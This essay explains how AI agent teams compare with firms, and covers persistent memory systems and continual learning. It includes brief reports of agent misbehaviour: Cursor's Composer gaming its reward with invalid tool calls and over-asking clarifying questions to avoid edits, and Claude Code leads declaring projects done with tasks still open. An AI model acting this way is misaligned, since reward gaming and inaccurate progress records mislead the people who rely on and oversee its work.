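# Persistent memory, continual learning and mixed-model teams: when findings about firms apply to AI systems

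## How do AI agent systems differ from firms, and when do findings about firms apply to them?

A language model is a program that writes text by continuing the text it receives. Its output depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training that normally stay fixed while people use the model. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a file editor or a web browser, so that it can take many steps toward a goal. Developers now often put several agents on one job, forming a composite AI system. Such a system consists of several model calls or agents, along with their shared files, tools and coordinating software, working toward one assigned goal.

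People talk about AI agent systems as if they were firms, with teams, managers, reviewers and committees. Researchers have studied firms for most of a century, and people who build or oversee agent systems would like to use those findings. Some of the findings probably hold for agents, but others depend on things agent systems mostly lack, such as employees who remember what happened last year.

### One software project, several agents

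*Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, from the AI company Anthropic, describes an experimental feature of its programming tool Claude Code that shows how such a system works. Suppose a user wants a web shop. One agent, the lead, breaks the project into tasks (the database, the payment code, the pages that customers see), writes them on a shared list and starts a worker for each. The workers edit files in the same project. When a worker finishes a task, it marks it complete and takes the next available one. Workers can't claim a task that depends on another until the other is complete, and a file lock stops two workers from claiming the same task. Workers can also message each other through mailboxes, which are files on disk. At the end, the lead combines the results.

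The harness is the software around the models that feeds them text, runs their tools and stores their files. It does much of what managers and office systems do in a firm. Each worker has its own context window, the text that a model can take into account at one time. A new worker's window holds the project's standing instructions and the lead's written assignment, but not the conversation in which the user told the lead what the shop was for. If the lead leaves a detail out of the assignment and no file contains it, the worker can't act on it. Anthropic warns that two workers who edit the same file will overwrite each other's changes, and advises users to give each worker different files.

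Some systems have no lead agent. In early 2026, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 agents write a compiler (a program that turns source code into something a computer can run). Carlini explains in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that no agent coordinated the others. Each one claimed a task by writing a small text file, did the work, merged it with everyone else's and moved on. By contrast, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Willison, 2026) describes a system at Cursor, which makes a code editor, with planners, sub-planners and workers, plus a judge agent that decides at the end of each cycle whether the project is complete.

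### Four differences that may shrink

The most obvious difference is that agents, unlike a firm's employees, have no lasting memory. When a session ends, the contents of its context window are lost unless they were saved elsewhere. Carlini's agents each started in a fresh environment with no context, so he instructed them to keep extensive notes and progress files for later agents. Such files are a form of persistent memory, which is information stored outside the context window that later sessions or other agents can read. They help, but a new agent still spends significant time working out where the project stands.

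Notes alone don't solve the separate problem of fixed weights. An engineer who spends two weeks on a compiler gets better at building compilers, but in Carlini's project the model's weights were unchanged after nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks. Continual learning would change that. The term covers any lasting change during use to an agent's weights, memory, harness or tools that alters its later behavior, so a system can in principle learn on the job without retraining the model.

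Agent sessions are also short compared with the time people spend in a job. Even if all 16 of Carlini's agents had worked around the clock, their sessions would have averaged a little under three hours. The system can run much longer than any session in it. Cursor reports that its agents spent close to a week building a web browser, with hundreds of workers active at once, and more than three weeks converting a codebase from one programming framework to another. Some agents now have standing jobs. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* describes agents that share the daily upkeep of a codebase, each with its own task and schedule, while people set the goals and review the output.

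Finally, the members of an agent team are usually copies of one model. A Claude Code worker runs on the lead's model unless the user or a setting picks another, and the workers are Claude sessions in every arrangement that Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel* covers. Someone has to deliberately set up a mixed-model team, whose members run on different models or on separately fine-tuned versions of one model. *From Skills to Talent* (2026) also criticizes existing frameworks for fixing the team before the project starts and running every agent in the same software environment. The first criticism is a little too strong, since a Claude Code lead can start a replacement worker midway.

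Copies of a model may well make the same mistakes at the same time. When Carlini's agents reached the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, every one of them hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so sixteen agents achieved no more than one would have. The shared model doesn't fully explain this. Carlini blames the task, which was one large job, whereas earlier work had come in hundreds of separate pieces. He got the agents moving again by splitting the job, without changing the model. A mixed team might have spread its efforts sooner, but nobody ran that comparison.

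Developers are working on all four of these differences. Others look much less likely to go away, such as the ability to copy an agent or roll it back to an earlier state, and agents' lack of human motives.

### What a stated plan leaves out

Mintzberg and Waters (1985), in *Of strategies, deliberate and emergent*, distinguish an organization's intended strategy, which is what it planned to do, from its realized strategy, which is the pattern in what it did. The strategy is deliberate if the pattern matches the intention, and emergent if the pattern formed without any intention or in spite of one. For example, suppose a manufacturer plans to sell expensive machines to large customers, but its sales staff keep landing small orders and the factory adjusts. After three years the firm is a discount supplier, and this strategy is emergent because the firm's actions formed a consistent pattern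 that nobody chose.

Purely deliberate and purely emergent strategies are rare. A strategy is perfectly deliberate only if the organization had precise intentions, virtually everyone in it shared them, and nothing outside interfered. A perfectly emergent strategy requires consistent action without intention. Mintzberg and Waters therefore treat the two as ends of a continuum and place eight types of strategy along it. In a planned strategy, leaders state their intentions and use formal controls to carry them out. In an umbrella strategy, they set boundaries and let others choose within them. In a process strategy, they control staffing and procedure but leave the content open. Further along, members may converge on a pattern by adjusting to one another (consensus), or outside forces may dictate it (imposed).

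Agent systems fall at different points on this line. A lead with a detailed task list is close to the planned end. Carlini's compiler looks more like a mix of umbrella and process. He fixed the goal, put most of his effort into the tests and the working environment, and let each agent pick what to do next. He didn't plan which agent would work on what, or in which order, but he could read this in the project's history afterwards.

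This matters to anyone who wants to predict what a system will do from its stated plan, because the plan gives only the intended strategy. Carlini asked for a compiler written from scratch with no dependencies. The agents produced one that can build Linux, but it relies on GCC, an existing compiler, for one early stage of booting an ordinary PC, because the code their compiler generated for that stage was over 60 kilobytes and Linux allows 32. Someone forecasting from the specification would have missed this dependency, as would a reviewer who checked only whether Linux started.

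The intermediate plans aren't much more reliable. In Claude Code, a worker can send the lead a plan for approval before it touches any files, but the harness approves the plan as soon as it arrives, without the lead reviewing it. Anthropic also lists cases in which the lead starts doing the workers' tasks itself or ends the project with tasks still open, and in which workers finish a task without marking it complete. The task list can therefore be wrong about which tasks have been done as well as which will be done.

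Plan drift is narrower than emergent strategy. It means that actions increasingly depart from the stated plan without anyone in authority having decided that they should. If the user changes the goal halfway through, that is a decision, not drift. If a manager notices an unplanned pattern and approves it, the pattern was emergent but the firm has now adopted it. To tell these cases apart, an observer needs a record of what was done and who decided what. Mirabeau, Maguire and Hardy (2018), in *Bridging Practice and Process Research to Study Transient Manifestations of Strategy*, propose a three-stage method for tracking strategy in organizations, including strategy that goes unrealized or proves "ephemeral". Agent systems should be easier to track than firms, few of which record as much as Carlini's setup did. His harness saved a log file for each session, and his version history kept the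 changes that agents merged.

### When a finding carries over

A finding about firms applies to a composite AI system only if the system has the mechanism that produced the finding, not just a similar organization chart.

Designers of earlier multi-agent systems could compare hierarchies, teams and markets of software agents without asking how an agent would respond to authority. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026) points out that with language models, this response is itself a variable. The experiment compares two kinds of team that differ only in whether the manager agent can just comment on a worker's output or can issue a directive that binds the worker. A finding about hierarchy that assumes people mostly follow orders can't establish what happens in the second kind of team, so someone has to measure whether the workers comply. *OrgAgent* (2026) identifies a similar gap,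 since the literature on organizational structure is mainly about people and does not explain how to build structure into a team of agents.

The learning curve is a finding about firms that depends on memory. Factories usually make each unit more cheaply the more units they have already made, because workers get practiced, engineers remove faults from the process, and the firm keeps the improvements. If an agent system starts each job with empty context windows, no notes and the same weights, nothing from the first job reaches the hundredth, so there is no reason to expect the hundredth to cost less. Persistent memory makes a learning curve possible, to the extent that the notes contain something useful and later sessions act on it. Carlini's agents had notes, tests and a growing codebase, so they had part of what a learning curve requires. But the largest improvement he reports came from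 Anthropic training a better model, not from an existing model improving with practice. He had tried the same project with earlier models, and Claude Opus 4.5 could not compile any large real program, while its successor, Opus 4.6, compiled Linux.

The other example depends on career motives. Economists have long argued that people work hard early in their careers partly to impress future employers, so a firm can motivate a new recruit with weaker bonuses than it needs for someone about to retire. An agent has no future employer to impress and no retirement, so it lacks these motives. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (Xian, Gabison and colleagues, 2025) compares firms with agent systems and shows what replaces the contract.

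| | What shapes it in a for-profit firm | What shapes it in an agent system |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Strategy, size, environment | The task and engineering limits |
| Actors | People with bounded rationality | Language-model agents |
| Goals | Management | The user or the provider |
| Incentives | Contract, visibility of the work, balance of risk and reward | A reward function, specified in the design or in deployment |
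| Oversight | Directors or trustees | The platform's creators, under regulation |
| Scaling | Industry, structure, technology | Structure, interactions, resources |

A reward function is a rule that scores what a system does. It can push an agent toward effort or shortcuts, depending on what the designers chose to score. A worker's age and prospects are not involved, so the finding about bonuses and retirement does not carry over. The table has no row for what the members remember or how long they stay. Those features are now changing, so the table is of little help in predicting which findings will start to apply.

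Xian and colleagues also propose a test for borrowed principles. They call a principle constructive if the system scores better on average, over a set of tasks, than it does under a baseline principle. This is a sensible test for engineers, but it doesn't replace the question about mechanisms, because a practice can raise scores for reasons unrelated to why it works in firms. The benefit may disappear when the memory or the model changes, and engineers couldn't predict that from the score alone.

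The rule has limits. If the mechanism is absent, the finding gives no reason to expect the behavior, but the behavior may still have another cause. For example, a lead agent that declares a project finished with tasks still open looks a lot like an employee slacking off. A firm might respond by changing the employee's contract, whereas Anthropic advises telling the lead agent to keep going. Researchers also often disagree about which mechanism produced a finding, and a single finding may have several, so in those cases the rule can give only a partial answer.

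The research on firms that seems most useful to put through this test is the work on departures from plans, on routines and on turnover. Routines are patterns of action that several members of an organization repeat together without deciding afresh each time. Turnover is the replacement of members, which for an AI system can mean replacing a session, an agent or the underlying model. The mechanism behind each set of findings may be present in AI systems now, may appear as memory and learning improve, or may be unlikely to appear at all.

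### Liu's partial analogue

*The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (Liu, 2026) is the fullest attempt so far to work out how much of organization theory applies to agents. Liu calls groups of agents a "partial organizational analogue". Like organizations, they divide work into roles, coordinate parts that depend on each other, repeat recognizable sequences of action, pass work across boundaries, and produce results that no single member produced. But firms sustain these patterns through motivation, identity, trust, employment and accountability, whereas groups of agents rely on prompts, memory, tools, checks and permissions. For example, a hierarchy saves attention in a firm because employees accept their roles and answer for their work, but among agents it may just add rounds of summarizing, each of which loses detail.

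Liu's central mechanism is "contextual transaction cost". The economists Ronald Coase and Oliver Williamson explained the boundaries of firms by the costs of dealing with others, such as searching, bargaining and enforcing contracts. For agents, Liu argues, the costly transaction is often moving context, which means making what one agent has worked out usable by another agent, a memory store or a human reviewer. The cost of each step is a weighted sum of six components: tokens and delay, the handoff itself, detail lost in compression, drift in meaning, checking, and governance. More agents are worthwhile only when the gains from specialization, parallel work, diversity and verification exceed the added contextual cost, computing cost and governance risk. On Liu's account, five copies of an agent with the same model, prompt and sources may be less diverse than two agents with different models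 and independent evidence.

The argument is stronger than the evidence for it. Liu simulated 8,000 tasks under seven forms of organization. Compared with a single agent, a system that changed its form to suit the task raised the chance of success by 23 percentage points, and one built on shared memory raised it by 19. A hierarchy lowered it by 12 points and a debating committee by 24. But these results follow from assumptions Liu built into the simulation, including which features of a task raise contextual cost. The main measure, collective efficiency, is quality times the probability of success, divided by a term that grows with total cost, which includes contextual cost. Efficiency was 91 percent lower in the highest-cost quarter of cases than in the lowest-cost quarter, partly because cost is built into the formula for efficiency.

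Liu also ran real models, and the ranking changed. With commercial models, at 12 runs per form, the single agent scored 81 on efficiency, the adaptive system 54 and the shared-memory system 45. Shared memory had the highest quality, at 94 against 92 for the single agent, but with so few runs that gap could easily be noise. With small open-source models, at eight runs per form, the single agent was again the most efficient, while a pipeline of agents raised quality from 69 to 76. Liu suggests that one agent may be enough when a task is small, low-risk and within a strong model's abilities, which seems right. However, none of the forms averaged more than four handoffs per run, so we can infer very little from these results about context overhead in a project like Carlini's, where agents inherited files from hundreds of sessions that had already ended.

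## How well does persistent memory work?

The notes and progress files that Carlini's agents left for each other are close to the simplest form of persistent memory. Newer systems have more parts. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (6 November 2026) starts from the problem that an agent must decide what is worth remembering before it knows what comes next.

The study counts as memory only knowledge that an agent gains from its tasks or users and stores for later sessions, according to 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构*, an article on the Chinese technology site DoNews. This definition excludes changes to the model's weights, anything the model picks up within a single session, and the summaries a harness makes of a long conversation so that the agent can continue it.

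### From one session to the next

Suppose an agent is answering questions about a company's sales database. It spends most of an hour on one question because the column labelled "date" holds the shipping date, not the order date. A memory system should save the next agent that time.

First, the harness keeps a session log, a word-for-word record of every question, query and error message. The log contains the answer, but it is long, and a later agent would have to know what to search for. So the agent also writes notes as it works, in this case a line saying what "date" means. After some months there may be hundreds of notes, as well as reports and manuals. A third layer organizes all this into a knowledge base, such as a wiki whose sales page links to its returns page. The fourth layer is text that the harness puts into the context window at the start of every session. If most questions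 involve dates, the line about dates belongs there, so the agent doesn't have to look for it.

That last layer can't hold much. 杨 reports that too much preloaded text uses up tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and makes the model worse at following instructions. Any mistake in the layer also carries over to every later task.

In offline review, a model rereads the logs and notes between sessions, corrects notes that don't match the logs, revises the wiki, and moves the most useful items into the preloaded text. Anthropic calls this "dreaming". Thomas points out in *Claude tournait en rond dans Pokémon* that the model is checking and reorganizing files, and that its weights stay the same. Anthropic released the feature to some developers in May 2026. They can choose how often it runs and whether its changes take effect automatically or only after a person reviews them,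 according to Techzine's *Anthropic introduces "dreaming" for Claude Managed Agents*.

Even a correct note may not be loaded when an agent needs it. *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) describes an agent framework that had saved a rule for every puzzle in a recurring set. The framework chose six memory entries to load before seeing the next puzzle, so it loaded the right rule on only 40 of the 154 occasions (26%) when that rule was available.

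### Database questions and Pokémon

The clearest evidence that memory helps comes from a set of database questions in CL-Bench, a continual-learning benchmark. They test whether a model can work out rules from the questions it got wrong and apply those rules to later ones. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 研究称 Claude AI 智能体可以靠“做梦”变得更聪明*, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.838 with memory and 0.655 without it, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged 0.833 and 0.644. Having memory affected the scores far more than which of the two models was used.

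How well memory works also depends on what the model writes down. 杨 reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 recorded guesses it hadn't tested, whereas Opus 5 was the first to complete the whole cycle of failing, working out why, checking the explanation and saving the rule. Opus 5's files held tested rules, earlier answers and warnings about traps. Instructions to record only failures made memory less useful. According to a Hungarian account, Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket*, the stronger Claude models did better when the researchers told them only that they could take notes for later tasks and let them choose what to write.

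An average score doesn't show whether the agent keeps improving, though. An agent that does should do better on the fiftieth question than on the tenth, but one that learned a few rules early and then stopped improving could have the same average. Lorica recommends running the agent alongside an identical one that starts every task with an empty memory, then comparing their accuracy, cost and how often a person has to step in as familiar work comes back.

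Anthropic also looked at note-taking in Pokémon Red, a video game in which players earn badges by beating the leaders of gyms. Two models each had a folder where they could write and read notes. After about 10,000 steps, Qubit reports, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had 413 files in 225 folders, with nearly a million characters of notes, and had won one badge. Claude Fable 5 had ten files (杨 gives nine) with about 43,000 characters, and had won four. Sonnet 3.7 often opened a separate file for each battle, item and character. These files soon went out of date, and the model spent more and more time tidying them. At one point it created and deleted files for 17 steps without making a move in the game. Fable 5 recorded strategies it had tried and rules it had worked out. It didn't record its money or position, which it could read off the screen.

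This comparison can't establish that short notes work better than long ones. As Thomas notes, each model played only one game. The models are also more than a year apart, and Fable 5 might well have won more badges than the other model even with bad notes or none. A better test would have been to give Fable 5 the 413 files and see how it played.

The false-note case also rests on single runs, but it is easier to interpret because both runs used the same folder of notes, before and after a correction. To reach Cerulean City, the player has to cross the Mt. Moon caves from west to east. Claude had noted that a Pokémon Center near the western entrance was on the eastern side, so whenever Claude left the building, it acted as if it had already crossed. In the run with the false note, Claude fell off the same one-way ledge three times, walked back to the previous town and never reached Cerulean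 City. Anthropic then ran dreaming on the folder. The model compared its notes with the session log, found the mistake and fixed it. With the corrected note, Claude went straight back into the cave and reached the city in just under 2,000 steps.

This correction depended on the log. If the harness had kept only the notes, the model would have had to go back and work out where the building was to catch the error.

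### A wiki built from 350,000 documents

Anthropic's largest test used about 350,000 internal documents, or 420 million tokens, from Stainless, a software company it bought in May. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 wrote, corrected and extended a wiki over 128 consecutive sessions. The researchers scored answers to 25 questions against a set of criteria. With the wiki as its only source, the model met 13 percent of the criteria at the start of the process and 48 percent at the end, Qubit reports.

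An ordinary search tool did better, at 53 percent (IT之家 gives 54). The wiki was still useful as a supplement, since with both the model met 61 percent of the criteria and used about 20,000 fewer tokens per question. But a gain of eight points on 25 questions amounts to about two questions' worth of criteria. Neither Qubit nor IT之家 reports how many runs were done for this test or for the database questions.

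Building the wiki also took many tokens. If the agents read the whole collection once, they used 420 million tokens, and at a saving of 20,000 tokens per question, it would take 21,000 questions to offset that. They may have used far fewer if they skipped most of the documents, or more because they kept revising what they had written.

A wiki seems to help most when a question draws on several documents. In another test, on documents about company mergers, Claude scored 87 percent on such questions with its wiki and 73 percent by searching the documents directly, according to Portfolio's *Az emberihez hasonló „álmodással” kísérletezik az Anthropic az AI-ügynökeinél* (2026). The wiki brought no clear gain on a task that searching for single documents could mostly solve, according to a Korean developer forum's *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026). This makes sense because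 a wiki can record a connection between two documents once, whereas an agent with only a search tool has to find it again every time.

### When the facts change

Notes that were correct when an agent wrote them can go out of date. *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether outdated memory can be worse than no memory. In the main test, an agent works through 160 tasks and has to choose a tool for each. It can't see which tool currently works, only whether its choice succeeded. Partway through, the right tool changes without warning.

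An append-only memory, which adds entries and never removes any, did well while the facts stayed the same. After the reversal it kept supplying the old answer, and its success rate fell below that of an agent with no memory. Zhou and colleagues built TEPA, which withdraws entries that newer evidence contradicts. They ran each test 50 times, and also tried a version with real file operations and another in which a user's preferences changed. The success rates during the reversal were as follows:

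| Test | Append-only memory | No memory | TEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of tool, simulated | 0.210 | 0.309 | 0.950 |
| Choice of tool, real files | 0.203 | 0.298 | 0.950 |
| User preferences | 0.138 | 0.837 | 0.872 |

Let ξ be the probability that memory supplies an out-of-date entry, and η the probability that the agent then acts on it. Out-of-date entries lower the agent's success rate by at least ξη, compared with a memory that had withdrawn them. Let b be how much the entries that are still correct raise the success rate, compared with having no memory. Append-only memory is worse than none when ξη is greater than b. For example, if the agent gets an out-of-date entry on 60 percent of tasks and follows it half the time, it loses at least 30 percentage points, so the correct entries must add more than 30 points for the memory to help.

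Overwriting the old entry with the latest one scored the same 0.210 in the simulated test. The system saved only successes, so the old entry stayed until the agent succeeded with a different tool, which is unlikely while the agent keeps following the old entry.

TEPA counts failures too. If later evidence has supported an entry s times and contradicted it f times, TEPA estimates its validity as (s + 1)/(s + f + 2). It withdraws the entry if this estimate falls below 0.3 after at least five observations, or if the recent success rate falls below 0.34 after at least three outcomes. Old, well-supported entries need the second rule because an entry with 20 successes would have to fail 49 times before the first rule removed it. Withdrawn entries go into an archive, where people can still see what the agent used to rely on.

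However, the agents in these three tests were deterministic programs, not language models. The results show what happens when an agent follows its memory mechanically, whereas a language model might notice that a note has just failed and try something else. TEPA also did less well in the preference test than the table suggests. Over the whole series, its best version did no better than having no memory, so it only undid the harm that memory had caused.

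Language models can mistake outdated facts for current ones, though newer models may do so less often. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) compares answers to the same 74 questions under two conditions of equal size. Qwen2.5 answered all 74 correctly in one condition and 33 in the other, while the later Qwen3 answered 74 and 65 correctly. The study classifies each wrong answer as a switch to an outdated value. All the questions come from a single history, so the numbers may not hold elsewhere.

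The damage should also depend on whether the agent can check a note against another source. *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) tests the two cases separately. In some of its tasks, a calendar tool gives the right meeting room, so the agent doesn't need memory and an old note can only do harm. In others, the agent has only the note to rely on.

Existing memory software handles replaced facts badly. *StaleBench* (2026) examines four systems and finds a different fault in each. A newer release of Mem0 dropped the step that decides between conflicting facts. Graphiti has that step but doesn't use its result when reading the memory back. LangMem either keeps everything or rewrites it as a chronology, depending on the model that runs it. ERASE, when run on a small model, edited facts that the new information hadn't mentioned. When ERASE ran on a stronger model, a model reading from its memory answered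 98 percent of questions correctly. That fell to 81 percent when new facts arrived under a shortened name, because the search step didn't find the old entry under the full name and so ERASE didn't replace it.

### Summaries of summaries

Notes can go wrong even when nothing in the world has changed. To keep its memory small, a system may replace old notes with a summary, later summarize that summary, and so on. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) warn in *Always-On Agents*, a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, that this can delete the exact identifier or date that a later action needs, even if the summary still scores well on overall recall. If each rewriting has a 95 percent chance of keeping any given detail, only about 36 percent of the details would remain after 20 rewritings.

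Changes in meaning are probably worse than lost details. One summary can turn "the export may have failed because of the date format" into "the export fails because of the date format", and the next can turn that into "never export dates". The guess is now a rule that nobody has tested, and a later agent can't tell it from a tested one unless the memory records where it came from. Ding and colleagues add that an old summary can override new evidence because the search step ranks it higher.

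The obvious remedy is to rewrite each summary from the session logs rather than from the previous summary, and to store each rule with a pointer to the sessions that support it. This means processing more text, because logs are much longer than notes. Qubit reports that Anthropic's researchers suggest checking notes more often if they go out of date easily or the model uses them a lot.

### When many agents write to one memory

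The same methods can pool what different agents have learned. According to Techzine, Dreaming looks for patterns across sessions and agents, such as a mistake several agents make or a preference they share. Agents can then avoid repeating a mistake another agent has made, but a bad memory entry also spreads between them.

Suppose an agent that handles refunds writes the note "manager approved a refund of $900, above the $500 limit". Another agent reads it and starts approving refunds of $900. The note is accurate, and checking it against the log would confirm that. But the log doesn't show whether the manager meant to make one exception or to change the limit, so someone with authority over refunds has to decide.

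Ding and colleagues propose six questions about any stored item: what permits it to influence an action (authority), who may use it and for which tasks (scope), whether anyone can revise it (mutability), where it came from (provenance), whether its effects can be undone (recoverability), and whether it is evidence, a preference, a policy, a skill or a commitment to act (actionability). Most of these apply to the refund note. It was evidence about one case, but the second agent treated it as policy. If a supervisor later deletes the note, a summary made from it may survive, and the refunds will already have gone out.

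Ding and colleagues find that the literature on memory concentrates on accumulating and retrieving information more than on governing it, recovering from errors or discarding information, and they call rollback the rarest capability. One of the benchmarks in *TRACE* (2026) addresses part of this gap by testing agents that return to a task after it has changed, some with memories that are still valid and others with outdated ones.

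Reviewing every change by hand would use up much of the time that agents save. It seems more sensible to have people review entries that grant permissions, set policy or go into the text that every session loads, and to let agents correct a note about a column name on their own.

### What memory adds to the comparison with firms

Memory is part of the mechanism behind the learning curve. The database test shows that an agent can use what it learns from one question to improve its answers to later ones. So findings about firms that depend only on an organization recording and reusing what it learns may now apply to some agent systems, provided that the records are accurate and reach the right agent.

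People meet that second condition much more easily than agents do. A bookkeeper who sees an odd invoice is reminded of a similar one from last year without deciding to search for it. An agent has to find the note or have the harness load it, and Lorica's example shows how often this can fail. Even with excellent memory files, an agent is a bit like a new employee each morning in an office with excellent filing, although it can search the whole archive within minutes of starting, which a human recruit can't.

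Reading a note also doesn't build skill the way practice does. A note about the date column prevents one mistake, but making the agent better at databases in general might require changing its weights. The agent may not follow a rule even when it's in memory, and memory doesn't supply the human motives that agents lack.

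## Can AI agents learn on the job?

Agents' ability to get better at a whole kind of work, beyond avoiding the mistakes recorded in their notes, depends partly on where in the system lasting changes are possible.

### Where a lesson can go

Suppose an agent maintains a web shop's code and discovers, after an hour of confusing errors, that the tests only work when the computer's clock is set to UTC. The lesson stays in the context window for the rest of the session, along with every error message that led to it. The agent can also save the lesson to persistent memory for later sessions. Or it can build a tool, such as a script that sets the clock and runs the tests, which works even if the next agent doesn't know why the clock matters. A change to the harness could set the clock at the start of every session. Harness changes could also alter how the work proceeds, for example by having a second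 agent review every payment change.

Finally, a lesson can be stored in the model's weights. Training would be a clumsy way to store one fact about a clock, but it can give the model a general habit of checking time zones when tests fail for no visible reason.

*GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark of business tasks for agents that update themselves, models an agent's output y as a draw from P(y | C, θ), where θ is the model's weights and C is everything else that shapes the output, including the prompt, memories, skills and harness code. Most agents that learn during use change only C, because text is easy to edit, takes effect immediately and can be read by a person. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, counts a stored record as part of this learning only if the agent reuses it.

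The simplest way to reuse experience is to keep all of it in the context window. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach with memory systems on six kinds of work, from database queries to poker. (This is the CL-Bench that Anthropic took its database questions from.) It measures the share of the possible improvement each system achieved. For example, a system that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has gained 15 of a possible 60 points, or 25 percent.

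The best result was a gain of 25.4 percent, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in context. The same model gained 18.2 percent with a notepad instead. Among the systems running GPT-5.4, full history and a memory product called Mem0 each gained about 20 percent, while ACE, which maintains a playbook of lessons, gained 8.6 percent at more than three times the cost.

Newer models may use written memory better. On the database questions, memory closed about 53 percent of the gap between Claude Opus 5.5's score without it and a score of 1, but those questions are only one of the six kinds of work. The full history also won't always fit in a model's context window. The benchmark's sequences had tens of problems each, but an agent that works for a year would fill any current window.

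### Why new training erases old skills

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of old abilities when developers train a model on new material. For example, suppose a model has only two weights, both set to 1. For question A, the model adds the two weights and answers 2, which is correct. For question B, it uses only the first weight and answers 1, but the correct answer is 3. Training on question B raises the first weight to 3, which corrects the answer to B but changes the answer to A from 2 to 4.

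With weights of 3 and −1, the model would have answered both questions correctly. Training on B alone didn't favor these weights, but training on A and B together would have. Developers therefore often mix old examples into new training, though the number of old examples grows as the model learns more.

The effect is large in real models. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, taught 1,000 trivia facts, one after another, to a model with 1.3 billion weights. The model's score on unrelated questions fell by 89 percent when they updated all the weights, and by 71 percent when they used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones.

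Agents with frozen weights can forget too, because tasks can share a prompt, and changes made for one task can undo what the agent learned for another. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, gave agents running on Gemini 3.6 Flash a block of 50 requests with missing details that the agent had to ask the user for. The next 50 requests supplied every detail, and unnecessary questions counted against the agent. One method, GEPA, kept rewriting a section of the prompt that applied to every task. At first, the agent asked for missing details in no more than 6 percent of cases. This rose to 30 percent after the first block, then fell to 11 percent after the second. Its accuracy on requests with missing details rose by 15.5 percentage points after the first block, but only 2.5 points of that gain remained after the second.

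GEPA replaced one habit with its opposite, although a rule to ask only when something is missing would have suited both blocks. Another method, ReasoningBank, kept each lesson as a separate memory and loaded the one whose original request looked most similar to the new request. This avoided overwriting, but the two kinds of request look nearly identical, so by the end it loaded a memory from the wrong block for 52 percent of the requests with missing details.

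Despite these losses, all three methods that Chen and colleagues tested finished ahead of the unmodified agent, by between 1.4 and 3.7 points when averaged over four sequences of tasks. The third method, Meta-Harness, accepts an edit only if it improves accuracy on a set of test tasks. In two of the sequences, this check rejected at least half the proposed edits, which prevented most forgetting but also a lot of learning.

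### What users' reactions can teach

Training an AI system on its own work requires knowing which parts of the work were good, and the record of a job often doesn't show that. Suppose an agent takes forty steps to repair a checkout page, and the user closes the window without commenting. The user may have been satisfied or may have given up. If sales fall the following month, the cause might be the repair or the season. Even a complaint doesn't show which of the forty steps went wrong.

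Cursor deals with this partly through volume. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company trains its coding model, Composer, with reinforcement learning, which makes behavior more likely when a reward follows it. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns the users' reactions into rewards, and uses those rewards to update all the model's weights. The signal is so noisy that training needs large batches to make progress. Cursor then tests the new version and releases it if there are no significant regressions. The whole cycle takes about five hours.

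Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different users. Edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28 percent, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent. The gains are modest, and Cursor reports neither the number of users nor the margin of error. But Composer is a commercial product whose weights change in response to its work, while most other weight-update experiments so far have used small research models.

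Composer also learned behaviors that Cursor didn't want. At first, Cursor discarded training examples with invalid tool calls. Composer could therefore avoid a penalty on tasks where it was likely to fail by making an invalid call, and training reinforced this. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Composer also began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Some of those questions were presumably useful, which makes this behavior harder to correct than invalid calls. Cursor noticed that the model was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

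Composer learns on the job, but from Cursor's users in general, so one firm's programmers can't expect it to pick up the peculiarities of their codebase as an employee would. Cursor says it is exploring versions of Composer for particular organizations.

Frequent updates also make safety testing harder. In *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the online publication Transformer, the computer scientist Yejin Choi is quoted warning that tests done before release may no longer be valid if a model keeps learning afterward. Cursor tests every new version to address this, but that works only for problems its tests can detect.

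### Changing fewer weights, or changing them less often

In the two-weight example, the damage came from changing a weight that an old answer relied on. Sparse memory fine-tuning tries to avoid such weights. Lin and colleagues replaced one layer of their model with a table of a million memory slots, of which the model reads only a few for each token. During training they updated just the slots that the new material used much more than ordinary text did. They scored each slot i as follows:

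score(i) = [c(i) / Σc(j)] × log[(N + 1) / (n(i) + 1)]

Here c(i) is the number of times the model reads slot i while processing the new material, and Σc(j) is the total number of reads. N is the number of batches of ordinary text used for comparison (1,000 here), and n(i) is the number of those batches in which the model reads slot i. Suppose the new material uses two slots equally often, but one appears in 10 of the ordinary batches and the other in 900. The first scores about 43 times higher, so training changes it and probably leaves the second unchanged. For the trivia facts, Lin and colleagues updated the top 500 slots at each step. The model learned the facts at least as well as with the other methods, and its score on unrelated questions fell by 11 percent, compared with 89 and 71 percent for the other two.

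A smaller replication had less favorable results. In *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026) added memory layers to a finished model with half a billion weights and trained it on four-option medical exam questions.

| Method | Medical exam, % correct | General trivia, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 34.4 | 25.6 |
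| Sparse memory | 36.9 | 25.2 |
| LoRA | 39.0 | 19.3 |
| All weights | 39.8 | 16.3 |

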